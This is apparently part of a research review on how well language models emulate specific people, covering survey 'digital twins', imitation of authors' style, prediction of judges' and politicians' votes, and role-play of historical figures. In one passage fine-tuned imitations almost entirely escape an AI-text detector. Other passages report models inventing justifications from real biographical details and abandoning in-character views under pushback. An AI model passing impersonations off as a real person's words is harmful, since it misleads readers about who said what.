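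Peng and colleagues also propose the spread of answers as a benchmark for progress. This suits a simulation of a population, but it can mislead when the aim is to predict individuals. For predictions with the smallest squared error:

spread of predictions = r × spread of answers

where r is the correlation between the two. The less a predictor knows about people, the closer to the average it should stay. At its best setting GPT-4.1 had an average correlation of 0.23 with the participants, so its predictions should have spread about 23% as widely as their answers. The actual figure, for a typical question, was 63%. The twins varied too little to resemble a population, but more than their knowledge of individuals justified.

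### The interview study's eight measures

Park and colleagues tested whether richer material reduces such distortions. In the latest version of their interview study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulated 1,052 Americans, either from demographics or from an interview transcript combined with survey answers. They compared both with the real participants on eight measures and calculated:

share of gap closed = (D − R) / (D − H)

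D is the value for the demographic simulation, R for the one with rich material, and H for people.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages are off (in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Answers vary too little (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Answers have the wrong distribution (in steps on the answer scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
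| Answers to different questions are too closely related (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Attitudes collapse onto one dimension (share of variance) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Attitudes follow ideology too closely (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Experimental effects are too large (ratio to people's) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Choices in economic games are too profitable (excess over people's) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

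The median share closed is 53.5%. That median counts some problems more than once, since three of the measures describe attitudes that are too consistent with one another. The measures also describe the sample rather than its members, so at least the first five rows would stay the same if someone randomly matched each complete set of simulated answers with the wrong participant.

The experimental effects were exaggerated partly because the simulated people behaved too much alike. In an experiment on power and trust, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the same option, while only one of 539 in the other condition chose it. Real participants' choices also differed between the conditions, but modestly.

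The result in the last row depends heavily on its definition, which counts only departures toward the choice that would earn the player most. When departures in either direction count, the rich material closed 42% of the gap with people, nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate. The generic model always cooperated in that game, and the demographic simulations did so 98% of the time. With rich material the rate fell to between 68% and 75%, close to the 64% for real people. In the trust game, where players could send money to a partner, people sent 68% of it, the generic model sent half, and all the simulations sent between 51% and 59%. "Hyper-rational" is an odd name for this, because sending everything would have earned the most, and the simulations mainly stayed close to the model's default.

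Park and colleagues compared how spread out each person's scores on the five main personality traits were in the simulation and in the person's own questionnaire. This is the closest thing to a measure of caricature in individuals. When the simulation used only survey answers, the typical simulated profile was 0.93 times as spread out as the real one. When it used only interviews, the ratio was 1.10, so high traits came out too high relative to low ones. Perhaps people telling their life story emphasise what makes them distinctive, and the model doesn't correct for this. The effect is small, but it is consistent with the complaints from Wellyanto's friends that the emulation overdid his greetings and emojis.

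### Personality from Facebook posts

Interviews and questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, but Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested material that people wrote for other reasons. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, they gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically around 870 words per person, and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They then compared the models' scores for five traits with that person's real scores.

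The posts helped only in some cases. For openness, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on a five-point scale with the posts and by 0.58 without them. Drawing scores at random from published population figures gave an error of 0.68, but that is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, giving everyone the sample's average produces an error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.49 points here, nearly the same as GPT-4's error with the posts.

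GPT-4's average error also combined an error of only 0.2 points for the quarter of people with the highest openness with one of 1.1 for the lowest quarter. The median openness score in the whole sample was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that assumed everyone was open-minded would show the same pattern. Across traits and models, predictions for people with unusually high or low scores were often too close to the middle. Any imperfect predictor will do this to some extent, but the models often predicted these people's scores no better with their posts than without them.

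In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 then answered in line with the profile for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people at the extremes. The three small open models were much less consistent, so a model can still drift toward typical answers when it is given a person's traits.

More text didn't reliably help either. As the researchers gave GPT-4 increasingly long portions of the six longest collections of posts, its error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often stayed flat. Park and colleagues similarly found that randomly deleting 80% of an interview reduced accuracy on attitude questions only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened interviews had about 1,300 words, not much more than the typical collection of Facebook posts. This suggests that the kind of text matters more than the amount. The comparison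 is rough, though, because Di Cursi and colleagues' models were years older and much weaker than Opus 5.5.

### Why one study found individuality and others didn't

Park and colleagues ran the generic-version test on 200 participants' answers to the General Social Survey. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic model on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the person on 73% (people agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time). They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction. By contrast, the mega-study's twins were closer to both the generic and the demographic versions than to the people they simulated.

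Scoring explains only part of the difference. On the General Social Survey, the rich simulations beat predicting the most common answer by more than 13 percentage points. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 was about one point less accurate than predicting the item mean.

The questions probably explain most of it. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and 92 of its items in the study correlated with ideology. The prompt also included a person's answers to the rest of the survey, except for the questions being asked. Those answers are informative, since decision trees trained on them and on other people's answers reached 72.6%, about the same as Opus 5.5. The interviews alone also produced much of the gain, so near-duplicate questions can't account for all of it. But without the survey answers, the simulations leaned slightly toward the demographic prediction.

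The economic games provide the best evidence because the people, the model and the material stay the same and only what the simulation has to predict changes. Rich material did not make predictions about the games more accurate, and correlations with people's choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews, surveys or both. The same simulations could therefore capture what was particular to a person on religion while giving generic predictions about money.

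The choice of model seems to matter less. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, reached 69.0% on the General Social Survey with the same rich material, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5. Changing the model also made little difference in the mega-study, though all its models were older than Opus 5.5. The mega-study's data are public, so anyone could test a newer model.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one study and hurt in others

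The studies also seem to disagree about fine-tuning, but they trained the models on different things.

| Model | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The participants' earlier survey answers | 19 new studies | Person-by-item signal recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 participants' records with answers | Retested questions | Person-by-item signal recovered fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points |
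| Qwen2.5-14B | Answers from 170 studies | 40 other studies | De-meaned R² of 0.7% or 1.8%, depending on the training method |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions | The same questions, new people | Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% |

In the case where fine-tuning clearly helped, the model had trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions, so it could learn both the usual answer and which kinds of people depart from it. When Park and colleagues repeated the training with demographics instead of interviews and surveys, accuracy reached only 62.2%. That model had seen the same answers, so learning the averages can't explain most of the gain, which also depended on detailed information about each person.

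The advantage disappears when the questions change. On the 40 new studies, neither fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B model did noticeably better than GPT-4o mini, a different small model without such training, which scored 1.8%.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made its output look more human without making it more accurate about individuals. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the gap between its averages and people's grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that gap may have arisen because the fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. When Peng and colleagues forced it to answer in a fixed format, the gap was only 9.5 points. Even then, its de-meaned R² was 1.9%, lower than that of any full-record version without fine-tuning.

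This explanation fits GPT-4.1 mini less well. If its 500 training records included answers to the retested questions, it had much the same opportunity to learn from them as Qwen3.5-27B and should at least have learned the average answers. But the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Toubia's team did not report which participants they used or exactly how they trained the model, so the cause could be the training procedure rather than the data.

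Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gap across the eight distortions, compared with 53.5% for Opus 5.5 with prompting alone. It closed the whole gap on experimental effects, but it had been trained on other participants' responses in those same experiments. It did not fix the distortion in the economic games, where it had a low error because it gave nearly everyone the same choices.

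Fine-tuning a model on Brouwer's papers and e-mails would be more like the GPT-4.1 case, since the model would learn from questions she has already answered. To copy the successful case, her colleagues would first need hundreds of other researchers to answer each new question, which would take longer than asking Brouwer directly.

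## Writing like an author and judging like an author

Fine-tuning on people's earlier survey answers made models worse at predicting those people's new answers. Fine-tuning works much better for prose, and models fine-tuned on an author's books can now imitate that author more convincingly than trained writers can. But most tests of written imitation give the model the content and score only the style, so an emulation could pass them without having any of the author's judgment.

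### How a computer measures style

Stylometry measures writing style as a set of habits that a program can count. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are especially useful, because everyone needs them whatever the subject and few writers notice how often they use each one. Sentence length, grammar, vocabulary and punctuation also vary from person to person. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) studied 50 bloggers whose average sentence length ranged from 8.4 to 24.1 words.

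The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the same features in each, for example 60 common function words, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, u and v:

similarity = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if both texts use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

Newer methods learn which features matter. LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts, turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts by the same person. It needs a fair amount of text to work well. In Sawant's data, LUAR rated a pair of blog posts by the same person as more alike than a pair by two different people 76% of the time. With five posts on each side of a pair instead of one, it did so 96% of the time.

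Researchers use such measures for two tasks. Authorship attribution picks the likeliest writer from a list of candidates, and authorship verification decides whether two texts have the same writer. A program can succeed at either for the wrong reason, because a text also reflects its subject. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express this by writing the probability that an author produces a passage t as:

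T(t) = ∫ S(t | c) dC(c)

C describes what the author tends to write about, and S describes how the author puts a given content c into words. An attribution program receives only the finished text. It may learn that Hanne Brouwer is the candidate who writes about deceptive models, and then attribute every paper on the subject to her.

Their method, EDITORS, is meant to make fine-tuning rely more on S. A language model first rewrites each training passage as plain statements with the same content. The researchers train a temporary set of added weights on these statements and find the directions in the model's internal activity that those weights respond to most. They then remove these directions while training a second set of weights on the original passages. On three attribution benchmarks, the method was up to 29% more accurate than the strongest earlier method.

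This way of dividing up a text is awkward for emulation because Brouwer's opinions belong mostly to C, so a model could reproduce S perfectly and still put anyone's opinions into her words.

### Imitating award-winning authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each writer and model received 20 excerpts by one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, along with a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in another passage by that author. They then had to write their own version of that passage in up to 450 words.

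The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the excerpt. They kept the test passages out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college graduates then chose between a human's version and a model's without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups could also see the author's original.

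The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each ratio compares the odds of choosing the model's version with the odds of choosing the human's. If p is the share of choices that went to the model, then:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The ratio of 8.16 for trained writers judging the style of fine-tuned models therefore means that they chose the model 74% of the time, not 89%. Converting all the ratios in this way gives:

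| Readers | Question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| College graduates | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Prompted models used more clichés, which partly explained why the trained writers disliked text that Pangram flagged. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, and authors with more published text were no easier to imitate.

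The trained writers' choices are better evidence about style than those of the graduates, who hardly agreed with one another. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers gave reasons that concerned narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax, while lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. Lay readers may therefore have chosen the passage that was easier to follow.

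The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with human imitators who worked from 20 excerpts, while each model had trained on everything its author had published. They also had only one fine-tuned passage per author, which they paired with three human versions. Still, the change from 29% to 74% among expert readers is large, and it is consistent with the results from emulating private messages, where fine-tuning supplied most of the style.

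But the prompt specified which characters appeared in the passage and what they did, so neither the writers nor the models had to decide what should happen. A novelist's judgment shows largely in those decisions, and the study didn't test them.

### Imitating everyday writers

A model's training data probably includes a good deal by and about Margaret Atwood. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six models could imitate 400 less famous people: 50 journalists, 150 people from the e-mail archive of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked for a new version of the text in the person's style. An attribution program then picked the five most likely authors. The table shows how often these five included the right person when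 Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text.

| Kind of text | Guessing | Model without samples | Model with five samples | The person's real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| E-mail | 3% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blogs | 5% | 20% | 44% | 96% |
| Reddit | 5% | 19% | 36% | 90% |

The model's apparently near-perfect imitation of journalists is due largely to subject matter. It scored 88% without any samples of their writing, because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. On blogs and Reddit, where style matters more, the samples helped, but the imitations were still far less recognisable than the real texts.

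Going from two samples to ten made little difference. Samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse, and for e-mail they cut the average success rate of three models from 69% to 36%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples from one narrow subject show less of the writer's range. Retrieval also tends to select passages on the same subject as the new text, so using it to emulate Brouwer may capture her views on that subject better at the expense of some of her style.

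Later models did no better at a similar task. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples fell below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of reviews by one person from pairs by two.

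| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro did well largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Gupta and Ishihara found 58 such matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. With the other prompt, which firmly prohibited copying, the model's number fell only to 690.

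The test was hard because the researchers had chosen people whose own reviews all fell within the limit. All six models are also now at least a generation old. Still, it is striking that models that could write competent software mostly failed to pass for a particular Amazon reviewer.

Sawant's results suggest why. He had Qwen 3 32B, a fairly small open model, imitate his 50 bloggers using samples of their writing, a written profile of their style, or samples with statistics and examples of what to avoid. On LUAR's scale, the average similarity was 0.756 between two sets of posts by the same blogger and 0.626 between posts by two different bloggers. The best of the three methods reached 0.508, so the imitations were, on average, less similar to their targets than two different bloggers were to each other.

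The model adjusted its writing to each person. Its imitations of the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for imitations of different bloggers. But these adjustments were small compared with the difference between the model's prose and any blogger's. A low authorship score can therefore mean that a text sounds like the wrong person or that it sounds like a machine. Sounding like a machine may hardly matter if the emulation is meant to help with research.

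A single measure can also score imitations higher than the author's own writing. Sawant had a language model list each blogger's distinctive traits and check whether a text showed them. Imitations based on a style profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. The profile and the checklist came from the same kind of summary, so the imitations were in effect written to criteria similar to those used to score them. The scores were almost uncorrelated with LUAR similarity or the use of function words. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that combining several different measures worked better than relying on any one. But a combination made up only of style measures still doesn't test whether the author would agree with the text.

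### The same manner with the opposite view

Suppose Brouwer writes this about tests for deceptive models:

"Bigger benchmarks won't help, because a model that can pass one test without having the ability it tests for will pass ten thousand the same way. I built one of these benchmarks, and it mostly failed to measure what it was meant to."

An emulation of her writes:

"Bigger benchmarks will help, because a model that can game one test won't be able to game ten thousand. I say this having built one that was tedious to make and measured little."

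The only change is that "won't" and "will" have swapped places. The joke still works, since her small benchmark might have failed because it was small. A second emulation gets her view right in prose she would never write:

Larger benchmarks would probably not help, because a model that can fool one evaluation could plausibly fool many more.

We can score both against what Brouwer wrote. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap between two texts, takes the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both, even with gaps, and divides its length by the texts' average length.

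| Measure | Her manner, opposite view | Her view, flat prose |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity of punctuation | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Agrees with her about larger benchmarks | No | Yes |

The passage that contradicts her scores better on every measure of style. Word counts can't register the change, because both passages contain exactly the same words. LUAR's score might move slightly because it takes word order into account, but it is trained to group texts by author regardless of their claims. Nothing in the change should trigger an AI detector either. Measures that compare the meaning of whole passages are less predictable, since the two passages are about the same subject and differ in a single claim.

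The most reliable check is to compare each passage's position on larger benchmarks with Brouwer's own. Even this wouldn't catch an emulation that reached her conclusion for a reason she thinks is bad.

### Testing judgment separately from prose

Very few studies score a specific person's judgment separately from their prose. Most that do are about judges, who are convenient to study because other people can read the cases they decide, and because they publish their decisions and reasons.

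To predict how a particular judge will rule, a model needs information about that judge, because its own decisions differ from those of human judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) asked a language model to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. The model chose the legally correct answer every time, while human judges did so 52% of the time. Predicting the correct answer for every judge would therefore match only about half of them, without identifying which half.

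*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) came closest to isolating a person's judgment. It used 110 US Supreme Court cases that each had a majority opinion and a dissent. Models first read a justice's earlier opinions and scored them on 14 questions, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose. The average scores formed the justice's profile. Ten models then received this profile with the facts and legal question of a new case, but without the justice's name or prose, and had to predict a yes or no answer.

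The justices who wrote the two opinions in each case gave opposite answers, so a model without a profile scores exactly 50%. With profiles, the ten models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. A model can therefore predict some of a person's conclusions without help from their style. Park and colleagues' interview study also suggests this, because summaries of the interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as full transcripts did.

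The models were right about 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters, a difference the average hides. Without a profile, they gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, probably because they remembered many of the rulings. For dissenters, then, the test partly measures whether a profile can outweigh a model's memory of the ruling. Cases decided after a model's training would be a cleaner test.

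The profiles may also capture little beyond politics. One of the 14 questions asks directly about conservative and liberal views, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers left it out. But other questions, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantage, also divide American judges along party lines. A useful baseline would predict each vote from the party of the president who appointed the justice.

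Similarity to a judge's written reasons is weaker evidence that a model would decide cases as the judge does. *JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) fine-tuned models on the decisions of individual judges who write in Hebrew. It reports large gains in lexical, stylistic and semantic similarity, and describes the output as indistinguishable from the judges' reasoning. But rulings for a tenant and for a landlord can cite the same facts and statutes in the same voice, so a model can score high on similarity and still decide a case differently from the judge.

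Objections are harder to score than rulings, because a judge could reasonably raise any of several. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models ask questions that a named Supreme Court justice might put to a lawyer. They scored how realistic the questions seemed separately from whether the questions covered the legal issues, caught logical flaws and pressed the lawyer hard enough. In some tests, the lawyer did something absurd that a real justice would challenge, such as suddenly arguing for the other side.

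People often found the models' questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the issues raised in the real hearings. But the models asked too few kinds of question and agreed too readily with the lawyer. The researchers note that simpler evaluations would have missed both faults. An emulated researcher with the same faults would sound right but approve bad proposals. The study is weaker evidence about how well the models emulate individual justices, because its list of expected issues came from the whole hearing, so a model could cover the list by asking what any competent judge would ask.

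Comparable tests of editors and peer reviewers are hard to find, though their work would suit such tests. An editor's cuts and a reviewer's objections are specific and often on record, and a model can read the text they respond to. Studies of which ideas researchers prefer come close, but choosing between two ideas reveals less about someone's judgment than explaining what is wrong with one.

Brouwer's colleagues could run such a test. They would give her and the emulation ten drafts that neither had seen, and ask each for the three most serious problems in every draft. Someone would then rewrite the objections as plain statements, as EDITORS does with its training passages, so that nobody could recognise hers by the jokes. If the emulation's objections matched hers no more often than those of another researcher in her field, it would have learned the field's judgment rather than hers.

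## Famous people portrayed from training data alone

The Supreme Court study gave models a profile of each justice but withheld the name. People who ask a chatbot to answer as Charles Darwin or a party leader usually supply only the name and rely on whatever the model learned about that person in training.

### What a name brings with it

A model's training text includes a famous person's own books and speeches, along with biographies, news reports, sourced and unsourced quotations, and the opinions of admirers and opponents. Training adjusts one set of weights to predict all of this text, so a critic's summary of Darwin can shape a portrayal of him as much as his letters do.

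Training data also favours the views that it repeats most. Suppose an economist defended a tax in a book that 900 web pages discuss, then rejected it in an interview that ten pages mention. If a model portrayed her views in proportion to those pages, it would have her defend the tax 99% of the time. Real models can do better, for instance if the ten pages state clearly that she changed her mind. But no model can learn a view that she shared only with friends. Dennett's late doubts about AI, which took up little of his published work, are a real example of this imbalance.

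A model can also give a widely repeated account instead of what the person thought. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Most of its questions describe a kind of writer, but one asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have judged Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial report that credits Macaulay. A model with information about the period but not about Basu could easily choose that answer.

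The public may not notice such errors, because most people know a public figure only through the same public image. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) took questions and answers from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme Question Time and had 948 British people rate the panellists' real answers and a model's imitations. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) report in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* that people often found the imitations more authentic than the real answers. An imitation that is more typical of the person can seem more authentic without being more accurate.

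The moot-court study had a similar result. When raters compared possible questions from a justice, the best simulator won 56% of its comparisons, with ties counting half, and the justices' real words won 41%. Zhang and colleagues note that real justices sometimes make neutral or procedural remarks, while the simulators had instructions to probe the argument at every turn. The raters may therefore have preferred a justice who was always making a point.

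### What role-play benchmarks measure

Early role-play benchmarks mostly used fictional characters. *PersonaArena* (2026) lists several, including RoleLLM, with 100 character profiles, and CharacterEval, with 77 figures from Chinese literature. These benchmarks score whether a model knows the character's story, speaks in the right manner and behaves consistently. Ng, Tse and colleagues objected in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024) that models had probably seen text about the celebrities and characters in such tests, so the scores were weak evidence of how well the models could play an ordinary person.

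Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested this objection by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder. On CharacterEval, GPT-4o's score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 0.02, which could be chance, and a large Llama model's score did not fall. On a second benchmark, the versions with names won more comparisons than they lost.

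These small drops suggest that the name adds little once the prompt contains a full profile. But they probably understate how much the models relied on memory, because Peng and Chen hid only the main character's name. A profile of somebody whose friends are Ron and Hermione still identifies Harry Potter. A list of book titles or employers could identify a real person just as easily.

### Knowing too much

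A good portrayal also has to leave out what the person couldn't have known. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) tests this by having models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993 and answer questions about who was president of the United States, including in years after the person's death.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated why models fail at this. They used 40 characters from five cultural regions, half of them real. They first asked the model, in character, whether it knew of something the character could not have known. In a separate run, they asked it a factual question about the same thing, and the correct choice was "I cannot answer that question". A model playing Darwin might deny having heard of DNA in the first run, then accurately say what DNA does in the second.

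| Model | Recognised what the character could not know | Declined to answer the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% |

The models usually recognised the limits of the character's knowledge but answered anyway. For some questions about people outside the character's world, Han and colleagues also had the model play the person being asked about and asked it for a fact about that person. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 had recognised the limit but still answered correctly. In 510 of these, it also got the fact right when playing the other person, so it was drawing on stored knowledge, not guessing.

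The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because four of the five options were answers to the question, whereas a model in ordinary conversation could express confusion. Still, the results show that asking a model to play someone doesn't stop it from using its other knowledge. Averaged over the six models Han and colleagues tested, this failure was more common for characters from Spain and English-speaking countries (59% and 50%) than for characters from Indonesia and Korea (40% and 39%). They suggest that knowledge about well-documented characters is harder to suppress, though the questions for some regions may have been harder. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which stored knowledge lets a model play a known character without a profile but also causes errors.

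Training a model only on old text would prevent errors of this kind. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting current models to write as people of the past did not give convincing results. It describes a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and calls training on period text the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. But such models have much less text to learn from. In Underwood and colleagues' tests, models trained only on historical text did best at assigning high probability to real period answers, but commercial models wrote better answers. Models that reason before answering usually identified their own weak answers as worse than the real ones, so having them write several answers and choose among them might help.

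### Softened views and invented reasons

A model can also give an opinion that fits the person it is playing and then abandon it when challenged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing ten historical figures, including Darwin and Aristotle, and five general types from past eras. They wrote a false claim as the model's own answer, choosing one the person would probably have accepted, such as that a substance called the aether carries light waves. Then they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

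Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers for each figure, stood by the claim only 14% of the time, although it correctly said who it was in 98% of direct questions about its identity. A longer training method, which also had the model write about itself as the character, raised the 14% rate to 62%. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. The ordinary fine-tuning moved the period beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true.

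Some of this backing down could be realistic, since a scientist who hears that many experts disagree may well reconsider. The study also has no record of how Darwin would have replied, and a language model wrote the claims. But experts of Darwin's day accepted the aether, so he would have had good reason to ask which experts disagreed.

Simulated Supreme Court justices were similarly passive, objecting less than 10% of the time when a lawyer made political remarks that clashed with the justice's known views. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) finds that safety training makes models worse at playing villains and morally ambiguous characters. It may also make them worse at portraying historical figures with repugnant views, which would matter to a teacher who wants students to argue with a convincing defender of slavery.

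Invented quotations are harder to assess, because nobody seems to have counted how often they occur in portrayals of famous people. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that made-up quotations and references have already damaged legal cases and government reports. Kreutner and colleagues found a related problem in their simulations of politicians, where some of the models' explanations used real details of a politician's life to justify a position the politician had not taken. Such an explanation is more misleading than a wrong answer with no explanation, because a reader who checks the biographical details will find them correct.

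### Three ways to get an answer right

A model can correctly predict that a politician will vote against a trade agreement without modeling her as an individual. The prediction may come from a memorized report of the vote, or only from the fact that her party opposes such agreements. A model of the individual is needed only if the prediction is based on something particular to her, such as that she always puts farmers in her region first.

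A model can't have memorised a vote held after its training ended. It also can't recall answers the person has never published, and these can cover subjects that never come to a vote. The Dennett experiment used such answers, though with a fine-tuned model. Dead people can't answer new questions, so Underwood and colleagues took test answers from historical texts and left out well-known, much-quoted authors. To check for memorisation, they removed unpredictable names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

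Even when a test uses new votes or unpublished answers, a model can predict them from a person's party or role. To detect this, researchers need to compare the model with a baseline that assigns everyone the party's position. Suppose 36 of a party's 40 members follow the party line and four rebel. The baseline scores 90%, while a model that correctly predicts 34 of the loyal members and one rebel scores 87.5%. The model may still have captured information about that rebel, so a study should report results for rebels and loyal members separately.

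### Votes in the European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues came close to this design. They had models predict 27,770 votes that 710 members of the European Parliament cast on 47 proposals in 2024. All the votes took place after the stated end of training for Llama 3.1, their main model. For each proposal, the prompt included speeches from the debate, with the names of speakers, parties and political groups removed.

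About 77% of the votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" does well. The researchers used a score called weighted F1, which considers both how many of the actual votes of each kind a model finds and how often it predicts that kind wrongly. A perfect score is 1. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, had these results:

| Information about the politician | Score |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "for") | 0.666 |
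| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European political group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, group, party, country, age, gender and birthplace | 0.728 |

The name alone added 0.015 and the national party added another 0.041, so this model was predicting mainly from affiliation. A larger model would probably know more about each politician, but Kreutner and colleagues didn't test one with names alone. The large Llama model reached 0.793 with all the facts in the table and 0.779 with a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article.

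The small model sometimes failed to use relevant facts it had learned in training. When given only a name, its output included the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 politicians who belonged to one. Yet predictions for these 150 improved when the prompt included the affiliations and other facts. Users who want a portrayal of a famous person may therefore get better results if they include facts in the prompt, even ones the model has already learned.

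The study does not directly compare its predictions with each party's actual position, but the prediction errors suggest what that comparison would show. For centre-left and progressive groups, the large model usually predicted the group's majority position correctly, so most of its mistakes concerned members who voted against their group. It also almost never predicted an abstention, which politicians can use to avoid choosing between their national party and their European group when the two disagree.

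In another test, the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side. Simulated politicians from the far left and far right changed their votes much more often than those from the centre. When not assigned a politician, the model voted most like the centre-left and liberal groups, so it seems to have been less steady when playing people whose views were far from its default positions.

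A model that predicted a politician's votes perfectly might still misrepresent their private opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that recorded votes can reflect party discipline and the choice of what comes to a vote. A member who dislikes a bill but votes for it out of loyalty would look like a supporter.

### Recall and changing views in the Supreme Court study

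Recall was a much bigger problem in the Supreme Court study. Without a profile, models matched 91% of rulings, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. Some of that gap could reflect legal reasoning, but the cases date from before mid-2025 and the models came out in 2026, so they may have seen the rulings in training.

A model can still remember a case when the justice's name is hidden. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a profile that merely disturbed this memory would have left overall accuracy at 50%, so the gain shows that the profiles added information. Comparing justices who were appointed by the same party but disagreed about a case would show how much of the gain was specific to the individual justice.

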